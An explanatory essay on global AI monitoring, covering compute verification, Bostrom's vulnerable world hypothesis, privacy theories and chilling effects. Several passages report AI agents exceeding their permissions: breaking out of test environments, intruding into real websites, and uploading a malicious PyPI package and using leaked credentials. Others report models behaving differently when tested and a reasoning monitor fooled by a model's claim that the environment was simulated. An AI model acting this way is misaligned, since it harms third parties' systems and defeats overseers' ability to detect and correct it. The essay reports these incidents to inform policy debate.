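# Preventing AI Catastrophe and Protecting Privacy in Global AI Monitoring

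## What would be monitored, and whose privacy is at stake

Global AI monitoring means observing, across borders, who builds and uses powerful artificial intelligence systems, so that someone can intervene before a dangerous project causes harm. It is still mostly at the proposal stage, and the proposals differ greatly in what would be monitored. Some involve counting specialised chips in large data centres, others involve reading what ordinary people type to a chatbot, and a few involve tracking people through their daily lives. A *monitoring regime* consists of the rules, institutions and technical means used to observe AI activity and detect violations.

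The case for a monitoring regime rests on how bad the worst outcomes could be. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if everyone lived through it. A *mass-harm event* is a disaster that kills or injures very many people without ending humanity's prospects, such as an engineered disease that killed fifty million people and then stopped spreading. The difference matters for privacy because people have defended measures to prevent extinction that they would not defend if the aim were only to prevent a mass-harm event, and because a monitoring regime that became a permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe.

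Researchers describe three main routes from AI to outcomes like these. One is misuse, in which a person or small group uses AI to do something they could not have done alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives biological and cyber attacks as examples. Misuse by individuals also motivates the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some future level of technology will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

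Another route is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that nobody intended and people can no longer correct or stop it. Small versions of this have already happened. In *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, the commentator Görgen (2026) lists several intrusions by OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and into the portal of Australia's public health system. They also got into websites of two US government bodies. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found those last intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. None of these incidents came close to causing mass harm, but they are a fairly direct argument for letting someone other than the developer monitor AI systems.

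States that race each other also have a reason to skip precautions. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that nations in such a race may not have time to develop or test safeguards. Baker and colleagues add that a state that holds back alone may fall behind, so it will want proof that its rivals are holding back too. In this field, *verification* means checking that a party's claims about its AI activity are true and complete.

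These routes to catastrophe give reasons to monitor different groups. Rivalry is a reason to monitor governments, and loss of control is a reason to monitor the few organisations that build the most capable systems. Only misuse gives much reason to monitor the general public, since almost any user might have bad intentions.

### From chip to user

*Compute* is the computing power used to build or run an AI system. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because chips are physical objects, a few firms dominate several key steps in making them, and the largest projects need thousands of them in one place. One policy they examine is an international registry of AI chips. It could record the serial number, owner and location of every high-end chip. Most owners would be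 companies, governments or universities, so the registry would hold little information about private individuals if it left out home computers. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls.

The next stage is *training*, which builds a model from data by adjusting its numerical parameters, the *weights*. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and some laws impose duties on runs above a set total. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of AI chips running for multiple months. Activity on that scale is hard to hide because a power meter can detect it without anyone inspecting the code.

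A power meter reading by itself shows only that a building is busy. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could learn more. The developer first declares what it has run, and physically secured chips repeat parts of that work to check the declared results. The inspectors then add up all the declared work and compare it with the amount of computing that the power readings imply. A shortfall in the declared total suggests that the developer ran something it did not declare. But the repeat runs need the real code and data, which again raises the question of who may hold the developer's secrets.

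Other methods collect more detail. Network taps intercept the data that passes between chips. Security features inside the chips could make each chip log its own activity. Baker and colleagues rate this approach as the most transparent of the six they compare, but also one of the hardest to secure, since a state may not trust the chip's supplier. More conclusive records generally contain more information that a competitor or a foreign government would like to steal.

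The approaches described so far observe organisations. The remaining ones also involve individuals, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, which can include human informants, hacking and intercepted communications. A researcher at an AI company might have to answer an inspector's questions about a project, or an agency might read their messages without their ever knowing. Baker and colleagues mention better lie detection as a possible aid to interviews, but warn that people could abuse it.

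These personnel-based methods need little preparation, whereas states could probably circumvent the technical ones until research on them has advanced considerably. A regime that governments set up hastily after a scare would therefore rely on the methods that intrude most on individuals, even if those individuals were a fairly small professional group.

Training data raises a separate privacy problem. Much of it comes from the internet, as Sastry and colleagues note, and the internet is full of things people wrote about themselves and each other. An inspector with access to the raw data can see some of this writing, even though the people who wrote it aren't suspected of anything.

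Training produces a model, which is essentially a very large file of weights. An observer could record who holds copies of it, how well they guard it, and how it scores on tests for dangerous abilities. All of this information concerns the developer. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them, so outsiders cannot reach the systems that most need checking. Test scores are also weaker evidence than they look, because models have become better at telling a test from real use and may behave differently in each. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model and run them, so observers can examine the model itself, but they could not see what each copy does without monitoring the people who run it.

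The last stage is *inference*, the running of the finished model. When someone uses a commercial chatbot, their messages go to the provider's servers, and the provider can record the whole conversation along with the account, payment details and time. People tell chatbots about their symptoms, debts and quarrels, so this stage reveals more about more private individuals than any other. Monitoring it could also catch someone asking for help with a weapon, which is why some developers and policymakers favour screening conversations.

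Chip-level monitoring may also raise these privacy problems. Inference uses the same kind of hardware as training, and the rules that Baker and colleagues want to verify cover public deployment as well as development. Depending on where it sits and what it keeps, a tap on the data passing between chips that are serving customers could capture the customers' words, or data from which an analyst could reconstruct them.

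### Privacy, trade secrets and state secrets

People in this debate use "privacy" for at least three interests, and a design that protects one can leave the others unprotected.

Strictly speaking, only people have *privacy*, which is protection against others observing or using their life, thoughts, communications and data without justification. Companies have trade secrets, such as weights, code, training methods and customer lists. States have military secrets, such as what an intelligence agency uses its models for or how good those models are. Protection of these secrets is better called *confidentiality*. The harms also differ. A company whose weights leak loses money and perhaps its lead, and a government may lose a military advantage. A person whose conversations leak may face blackmail or arrest, and someone who merely suspects they are being monitored may stop asking certain questions.

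Monitoring can reduce users' privacy without compromising a company's confidentiality, and vice versa. If a chatbot provider scans every conversation on its own servers and reports the alarming ones to the police, every user loses some privacy, but the provider's trade secrets stay within the company. If foreign inspectors copy the weights of a model that has never had a customer outside the laboratory, the loss of confidentiality is disastrous, but citizens' privacy is barely affected.

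The technical literature on AI treaties mostly concerns the second kind of case, even where it uses the word "privacy". Baker and colleagues define their aim as confidentiality, meaning the protection of models, data and code from unauthorised access, above all theft. Other works use the looser word. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear treaties, calls for "privacy-preserving" methods of verifying hardware during inspections. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes a data centre that rival parties have all checked and that could run "privacy-preserving computations". In both, the information to be protected belongs chiefly to a state or a developer.

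This emphasis is reasonable because no agreement is possible without confidentiality. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the opponents are nation-states able to spend billions of dollars on defeating the checks, and such governments will not sign a treaty that lets a rival's inspectors take their best model. Some of the same techniques could also shield users' data, but "privacy-preserving verification" does not necessarily protect citizens' privacy. Sastry and colleagues are more careful than most to list threats to personal privacy separately from leaks of strategic or commercial information among the risks of governing compute.

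Citizens' privacy also depends on how a monitor chooses whom to watch. *Mass surveillance* collects or scans data about a whole population without prior suspicion of anyone. A provider that runs every customer's conversations through an automated filter is doing this, even if people read only a few of them. *Targeted surveillance* watches a person or organisation because of specific grounds for suspicion, as when police obtain a court order for the chat records of a man who has been trying to buy the ingredients of a nerve agent. A chip registry resembles mass surveillance because it lists every chip, whether or not anyone suspects the owner, but the objection to mass surveillance concerns the monitoring of people rather than chips.

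### The position in late 2026

No global monitoring regime for AI exists. Governments and companies disagree about what the risks are, which safeguards are needed and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Bello notes that in 2025 the United States revoked an order that had required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

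It has a voluntary commitment instead. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and senior figures from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of its wording. Each company promises to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats and to models that break into other systems. An internal team is to make sure the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether they do, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports.

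No public authority appears in that chain. Görgen reads the document as giving no public body the reports or the power to impose sanctions, and the published wording fits that reading. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026), likewise found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. The signatories allowed that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, in a line quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump also spoke of a ten-person board to police AI safety but did not say who would sit on it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*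 (2026).

The dates came only in December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and the companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The phrase "during training and deployment" matters for privacy because monitoring a deployed model may well involve looking at what its users ask. The published passages do not specify how much of that a company may keep or pass on.

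There is even less between states. Rugaber and colleagues report that the United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though Trump said days later that he had not wanted to do anything with China while the United States was ahead. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission have backed a Finnish and Norwegian call for an institution that would convene states when AI crosses certain levels of capability, according to Bello, and Singapore has proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, according to The Straits Times. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study by Chinese and Western researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judge that the available verification mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding ones both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

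Governments have not yet decided most of what a global regime would monitor. They could monitor only chips and power use, or also laboratories, staff and users. The choice depends on which kinds of monitoring are needed to prevent a catastrophe, and which of those intrude on people's privacy.

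## The argument that survival may require surveillance

The case for watching everybody, rather than a few laboratories and data centres, owes most to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (both helpful and harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

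The hypothesis itself is a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain a set of capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is his name for the world roughly as it is now, and he defines it by three features:

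1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism gets states to solve their common problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
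3. Diverse motivations. The world contains many actors with a recognisably human range of motives. Many of them pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. As a share of population, that is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. A disaster could meet this threshold but fall well short of extinction, and so count only as a mass-harm event. Bostrom chose the threshold to mark when the consequences of leaving the world as it is become bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic policing, which he thinks happens well before the point of extinction.

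Bostrom's main illustration is an imagined history called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Turning the idea into a bomb took several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and physics students would eventually have worked it out. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have wondered why. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but some people would have hidden theirs. In the version Bostrom labels optimistic, many cities are in ruins and governments enforce a ban on the materials with paid informants,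 police raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring.

### Four types of vulnerability

Easy nukes are an example of only one type of vulnerability, and surveillance of the population is much less useful against the others.

| Type | Bostrom's example | How devastation comes about | Would watching the population help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts converting the Earth into strange matter | People use a technology in good faith, and it has a hidden danger | Hardly, since nobody intends any harm |
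| Type-1 | "Easy nukes" | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is enough | Yes, and in the hardest cases little else would |
| Type-2a | "Safe first strike": the nuclear power that attacks first survives | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so | Doubtful, and it might make things worse |
| Type-2b | "Worse global warming": the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide | A great many actors each do slight damage because it pays them | Seldom, since states can usually hold polluters to account afterwards |

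Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on the combination of how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. Bostrom doubts that a technology qualifies if five semi-skilled people need a year to build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, since most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a germ that kills billions after a single release, the technology does qualify, because only one group anywhere would need to succeed. A weapon that destroys only one city also qualifies if hundreds of people could each make one at home.

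### The High-tech Panopticon

To stabilise a world with a Type-1 vulnerability, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction. Bostrom sketches how this could work in the "High-tech Panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see every cell.

In the imagined system, everybody wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, down to hand movements and nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places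 with adequate sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can conceal faces until an investigation needs them, and both people and software monitor the officers for abuse. Encrypting messages doesn't prevent surveillance, because the cameras record what people type and what appears on their screens. The names are deliberately Orwellian, to remind readers what else such a system could do.

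Milder versions are possible. In one, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymised feed and vote on whether the authorities should see more. In another, only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. The second would be targeted surveillance only if the list were based on more than weak statistical signs.

Bostrom writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the whole world population could wear tags for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. This figure, the best-known in the paper, is not an estimate of what the system would cost. For 8.2 billion people, it comes to roughly $1.15 trillion a year. He adds that at that price the system would probably pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes. That would make it attractive even to governments with no interest in preventing catastrophes.

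Bostrom also argues that governments might have to build a surveillance system before they need it. The system would take many years to set up, but governments might have only hours or days to react if, for example, a blogger explained how anyone could misuse a newly published laboratory result. Governments could build the system and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom concedes that even a system on standby makes oppression more likely, since whoever later takes control only has to switch it on.

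He does not recommend it. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance, meaning one that counts in its favour but that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of that reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He mentions some drawbacks, including that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make citizens guarded and conventional, but sets most objections aside as familiar and outside his scope. His practical suggestions are much more modest: better tracking of dangerous materials, background checks in some laboratories, and rules that make biotechnology suppliers verify their customers.

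### A libertarian's version

A philosopher with opposite political instincts has reached much the same problem. Huemer (2020), in *The Case for Tyranny*, calls it the one argument against libertarianism that he finds hard to answer. (He admits that he chose the title to attract clicks. What he has in mind is an intrusive state, without prison camps or a ban on criticising the government.)

He argues that freedom has so far been almost entirely good for societies. One of its few drawbacks is more crime, which has been bearable because a lone criminal could kill at most hundreds of people, or thousands in one extreme case. He expects this harm to grow because nearly every advance in technology has made it more potent, so that users can produce larger effects, and more efficient, so that those effects take less money, time and expertise. Technology has also stayed "pervertable", meaning that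 a tool that can do great good can generally do great harm. If these trends continue for long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply and easily.

Huemer considers three responses. The first, tight control of a few dangerous technologies, has worked for nuclear weapons, but there may be too many such technologies in future, and people may not recognise them all beforehand. The second, building defences, has the same problem, and defences also tend to cost more than attacks. By his account, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War that it would answer a missile defence system by building more missiles, because missiles were cheaper. The remaining response is to monitor everyone at all times, government officials above all. He also lists a fourth option, "a better alternative", which he leaves blank and asks readers to fill in.

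### The argument in premises

Neither philosopher sets the reasoning out as a formal argument, but together they supply the parts of one:

1. If technology keeps advancing, some technology will let an individual or a small group devastate civilisation.
2. Some of the people able to use it that way would do so.
3. Nothing short of pervasive surveillance would reliably stop them.
4. Pervasive surveillance would reliably stop them.
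5. The costs of pervasive surveillance are smaller than the harm it would prevent.

It follows that governments should watch everyone. Bostrom would accept only some of these premises, since he leaves the first open and declines to judge the last.

### Whether such a technology will come

Centuries of invention have not produced a black ball, and most people act as though invention never will. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls this attitude the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation "near-inevitable", even if it stays in the semi-anarchic default condition. This is only a rough opposite of the vulnerable world hypothesis, and Nielsen sees a continuum between them. For example, someone could accept the friendly version and still expect a disaster that killed two billion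 people without ending civilisation.

Nielsen, a scientist who took the friendly view for most of his life, now doubts it because the most destructive possibilities in nature look absurd until somebody understands them. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, was sure that the atomic bomb would never go off. A kiloton of explosive yield is a little over 4 trillion joules, which is about $50,000 worth of electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nuclear weapons stay out of ordinary hands because fissile material is difficult to make, not because of the energy required, and people in 1930 had no way of knowing that this barrier would exist.

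No experiment can settle the matter, because both hypotheses concern every technology that anyone might ever invent. The danger of a technology also depends on the society around it, so what would ruin one society might be a nuisance in another. Nielsen points out that fire is far less of a threat to a city with fire engines and building codes.

A different objection is that people need not draw balls blindly. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* proposes a map of possible technologies and their dependencies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that societies could find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He compares this to taking a broken car to a mechanic, who needs to understand how the parts work but doesn't need to monitor them all constantly. Forecasting methods for single industries already exist, and he argues that sceptics bear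 the burden of proving a general map impossible. He seems too optimistic about such a map, since mechanics learn from thousands of broken cars and nobody has seen a civilisation end. An accurate map would also show people which dangerous ideas are worth pursuing. Nielsen observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several ambitious people to start what became the leading AI companies.

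The first premise is therefore a reasonable worry, but nobody has established it. The case for surveillance is only as strong as this premise is probable, so a mere possibility supports it rather weakly, unless one weighs it by stakes so large that any possibility is enough.

### Who would use it

The second premise depends mainly on the number of people. Suppose that one person in a billion would end civilisation if they could. A world of eight billion people would then contain about eight such people, and if people's dispositions are independent, the chance that it contains none is *e*⁻⁸, or about 1 in 3,000. Huemer argues similarly that evolution and upbringing have made suicide and murder rare, but cannot make them rare enough when every person on Earth could end civilisation.

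That calculation assumes everyone has the means. If only ten million people had the necessary skill, the expected number of willing and able people would be 0.01. Destructive people are also often less capable than their ambitions require, and many violent groups want something short of the end of the world, so governments can deter them or bargain with them. A determined group may already be able to do far more damage than anyone has done, which suggests that the desire, the competence or both are scarcer than the argument assumes. But Bostrom cites the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them.

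Ćirković objects to treating the apocalyptic residual as a fixed quantity, because experience turns people into would-be destroyers. He suspects that living under totalitarianism is one of the main causes. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humankind and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If Ćirković is right, pervasive surveillance could become oppressive and radicalise more people, whose existence would then seem to justify more surveillance.

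Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many destroyers a given technology would require. It might be one, or it might be hundreds of thousands. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, halving the residual covers only about 0.3 of one order, which is 10 per cent of a range of three orders and 5 per cent of a range of six. The same arithmetic limits the Ye Wenjie effect, since doubling the residual would add about as little risk as halving it removes. For the effect to be decisive, repression would have to multiply the number of destroyers tenfold or more, and a novel is poor evidence for a figure like that. The objection does show that the second premise and the case for surveillance are not independent, because surveillance can change the number of people it has to stop.

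### Whether anything milder would do

Bostrom considers the alternatives to surveillance and finds that none works in general. Censorship fails once other scientists rediscover the secret. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are as common as glass. Deterrence does not stop people who are willing to die, and a few careless actors can undo everyone else's caution.

The words "in general" are important because one of these measures may be enough for a particular technology. Control of fissile material has been the obvious success. Other inventions can also counter a dangerous one. For example, cheap vaccines and good protective equipment would reduce the harm from an engineered virus. Someone who thinks most dangers can be countered this way may prefer faster research to more police. The usual reply is that a defence must be deployed as well as invented, and it may have to work everywhere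 all the time to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Defenders of the argument can also reply that a Type-1 vulnerability is, by definition, one that makes devastation extremely likely in the world as it stands, so if vaccines and masks would have prevented the disaster, there was no such vulnerability. This is correct, and it supports the third premise, but it makes the first a good deal less probable. The first premise must now be that a very dangerous technology will be available to many people and will also defeat every ordinary defence, every control on materials and every warning.

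### Whether surveillance would work, and at what price

Bostrom argues that whether even total surveillance could stop a given attack depends on how long the preparation takes, how visible it is, and whether an observer can tell it apart from activity that nobody wants to forbid. For example, an observer might easily see someone growing cells in a garage but find it very hard to judge whether they were preparing an attack. Bostrom still thinks existing technology, pushed to its limits, could deal with a considerable part of the Type-1 range.

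Coverage would also have to be worldwide. If one release of a germ can kill billions, one country without surveillance is enough to defeat the system. Bostrom concludes that in such a case even an otherwise admirable state whose constitution protects privacy could not be allowed to opt out. He compares such a state to a failed state that shelters pirates. The fourth premise therefore requires global governance as well as surveillance, and governments have been slow to establish such governance even to prevent nuclear war.

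Anyone with destructive plans would have a strong reason to seek a job running the surveillance system. Officials with the power to prevent a disaster might not use it well, either. Governments today keep many wasteful and polluting subsidies that they could end, because small, organised groups benefit from them. And a population that believed itself safe might let its other defences lapse, which would make the first attack the system missed much worse.

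The $140 covers only the equipment and its operation, not the harm that surveillance could do. People who know that someone may be watching tend to keep odd or unpopular ideas to themselves, and trust between people means less when nobody has the chance to betray it. At worst, the result could be permanent tyranny. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. That is a plausible forecast of what frightened people would accept, but it does not show that they would be right to accept it.

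Nielsen thinks the harm surveillance does to people's freedom might depend on how it is designed. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most of the people it cared about, and he is surprised by how little harm the large technology companies seem to have done with such knowledge. He acknowledges that the comparison is limited, because Apple has no power of life and death over its customers. He asks whether people could build "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it suppresses catastrophic risks and leaves ordinary freedoms at least as secure as they are today. He offers no design, but he is somewhat encouraged that past surveillance systems mostly lacked outside oversight, which leaves many obvious improvements to try.

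### What type of vulnerability AI is

If AI creates a Type-1 vulnerability, the argument applies in full. But in a note, Bostrom describes the race to build machine superintelligence as a real-world case of a Type-2a vulnerability. The leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to someone who will take greater risks. Only a handful of organisations could cause a disaster in this way, and none of them wants one.

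The events of summer 2026 were concentrated in this way. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, and Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds a separate case, in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access and then saw it take unauthorised actions.

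In a longer assessment that September, Anthropic counted four incidents in its own tests. In each exercise, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real, but it continued in most reruns from the same point.

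None of these incidents came near Bostrom's threshold, but they do indicate that an observer would need access to an AI developer's internal records. Anthropic found the incidents by searching its own, including those of its security testing team and its training runs, and a camera worn by every person on Earth would not have helped. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that contained the fourth incident. The second covered about 481 million and found nothing else as severe. Even a complete record did not guarantee detection. When the company tested new monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, the software missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the whole environment was a simulation. METR, an independent evaluator, has since agreed to investigate with access to transcripts and staff.

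One could class a larger accident of the same sort as Type-0, since the testers meant no harm. The classification depends on whether developers would still press ahead if they could all agree to slow down. Anthropic wants "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing frontier AI development", which suggests that at least one developer would rather go slower if its rivals did too. That preference is characteristic of Type-2a, where Bostrom doubts that watching citizens would help. It might help indirectly, for instance by making treaties easier to verify. But governments with tight control over their populations have also been better at taxing, conscripting and persuading them, and some of the bloodiest wars between states depended on those abilities.

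The dispersed kind of danger appeared in the autumn. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet observed attacks rising in step with the flood of newly discovered software flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers combined freely available hacking frameworks with cheap open models, or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents. Cheap, capable tools and people who wanted to misuse them were enough to cause this, without any race between companies or governments.

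This resembles a Type-1 vulnerability, but without the destructiveness. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC judged that the tools gave a typical attacker no capability they previously lacked. The tools did make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* accordingly advises organisations on how to protect themselves. So the premise that nothing less than pervasive surveillance would work is false for cyberattacks at their present level.

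Biology could be different. If a cheap model gave an ordinary user the skill to make a germ that kills billions, more people would have the means to do it, and the calculation about one person in a billion would start to matter. This is the version of the AI threat that supports watching everyone. Even then, watching everyone might not require the High-tech Panopticon. Companies could screen requests to their own models, including those that come through resellers. Surveillance would have to reach into private machines or rooms only to detect someone running an open-weight model at home.

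The same capability can move from one kind of danger to the other as it gets cheaper. Bostrom expects that some black-ball technologies would at first need specialised equipment and training, so only a small, identifiable group could use them for several years. Vetting that group would give time to prepare a more lasting solution. With AI, the group is the few companies whose most capable models nobody else can yet copy or match, and that time ends when an equally dangerous model is free to download.

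## How much privacy a reduction in risk can justify

Even if watching the public would lower the risk from AI, the reduction might be too small to justify what people would lose. Bostrom does not settle whether it would be. The comparison is difficult partly because people disagree about what someone loses when software, but no human, reads their messages.

### What privacy is for

Suppose a system scans every message anyone in the world sends to a chatbot, deletes nearly all of them within a second, and shows a human analyst about one in ten million. Most of the main theories of privacy imply that even people whose messages the analyst never sees would have grounds for complaint. The American judge Richard Posner disagreed in 2005, arguing that a machine cannot invade privacy merely by collecting and processing data, because it is not a sentient being. If he is right, only the people whose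 messages the analyst sees have grounds for complaint.

The most familiar account of privacy is control over information about oneself. Its classic statement is the legal scholar Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), which describes privacy as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and how far others learn about them. On this account, the system is wrong because nobody asked the users and they cannot refuse. It is less clear that they lose control of a message that software deletes at once, since no other person learns what it said. The account would also make the system acceptable if everyone clicked "I agree", even though people do that without reading the terms, often because they have no comparable service to go to.

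The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum thinks privacy depends on *contextual integrity*, which means that information is passed on according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, rather than on control. Patients do not control everything their doctors write down, and few of them feel wronged by it. Whether passing on information fits the norms depends on whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared. A doctor may describe a patient's symptoms to a specialist in confidence, but not to the patient's employer. Scanning chatbot messages for nerve-agent recipes might fit the norms, much as customers accept that banks report suspicious payments. The same software would breach them badly if it passed on questions about abortion or asylum, and the objection would be to what it looks for and who is told, more than to the scanning.

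One difficulty is that the norms for chatbots are only a few years old, and nobody has settled whether talking to one is like seeing a doctor, using a library or writing a diary. Nissenbaum judges new practices by whether they serve the purposes of the setting. Otherwise, any intrusion would become acceptable once people got used to it.

A third account starts from freedom. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kindly master. The legal scholar Andrew Roberts has applied this idea to privacy: someone who holds information about you, and answers to nobody for how they use it, has arbitrary power over you. By this standard, who can change the monitoring system's settings matters much more than whether analysts see only one message in ten million today. If an official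 could extend the search from nerve agents to strike plans by editing a file, that official would have power over every user, including those the software had never flagged. Such an extension would be *function creep*, the use of a monitoring system for purposes beyond the one that justified it. The objection would be much weaker if changing the search terms took a court order and a public notice.

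This last account seems the most useful for AI monitoring. Designers of monitoring systems usually promise that humans will see very little, and how reliable that promise is depends on the limits placed on the people who could break it.

People may not find a machine observer reassuring. *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024) reports four experiments comparing the two. In two of them, students on a video call thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" monitored them. After three minutes the observer told them they were not producing enough ideas. Students who thought an AI was monitoring them criticised the surveillance more and performed worse. In three of the four experiments, people under algorithmic surveillance also felt they had less autonomy. Schlund and Zitek suggest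 that people expect software to misread them and to make no allowances. The observers in these experiments were judging people's work, and a scanner that flags almost no one might bother people less. But the effect shrank when the researchers presented the monitoring as a way to help people improve, and nobody could honestly present a search for terrorists that way.

### How being watched changes behaviour

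In June 2013 newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme that collected data from Google, Microsoft and other internet companies. The surveillance had been going on for several years, but the public heard about it only that month, so researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after the news.

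*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords from a list that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The monthly average fell from about 2.78 million views before the disclosures to 2.25 million afterwards, or by 19 per cent.

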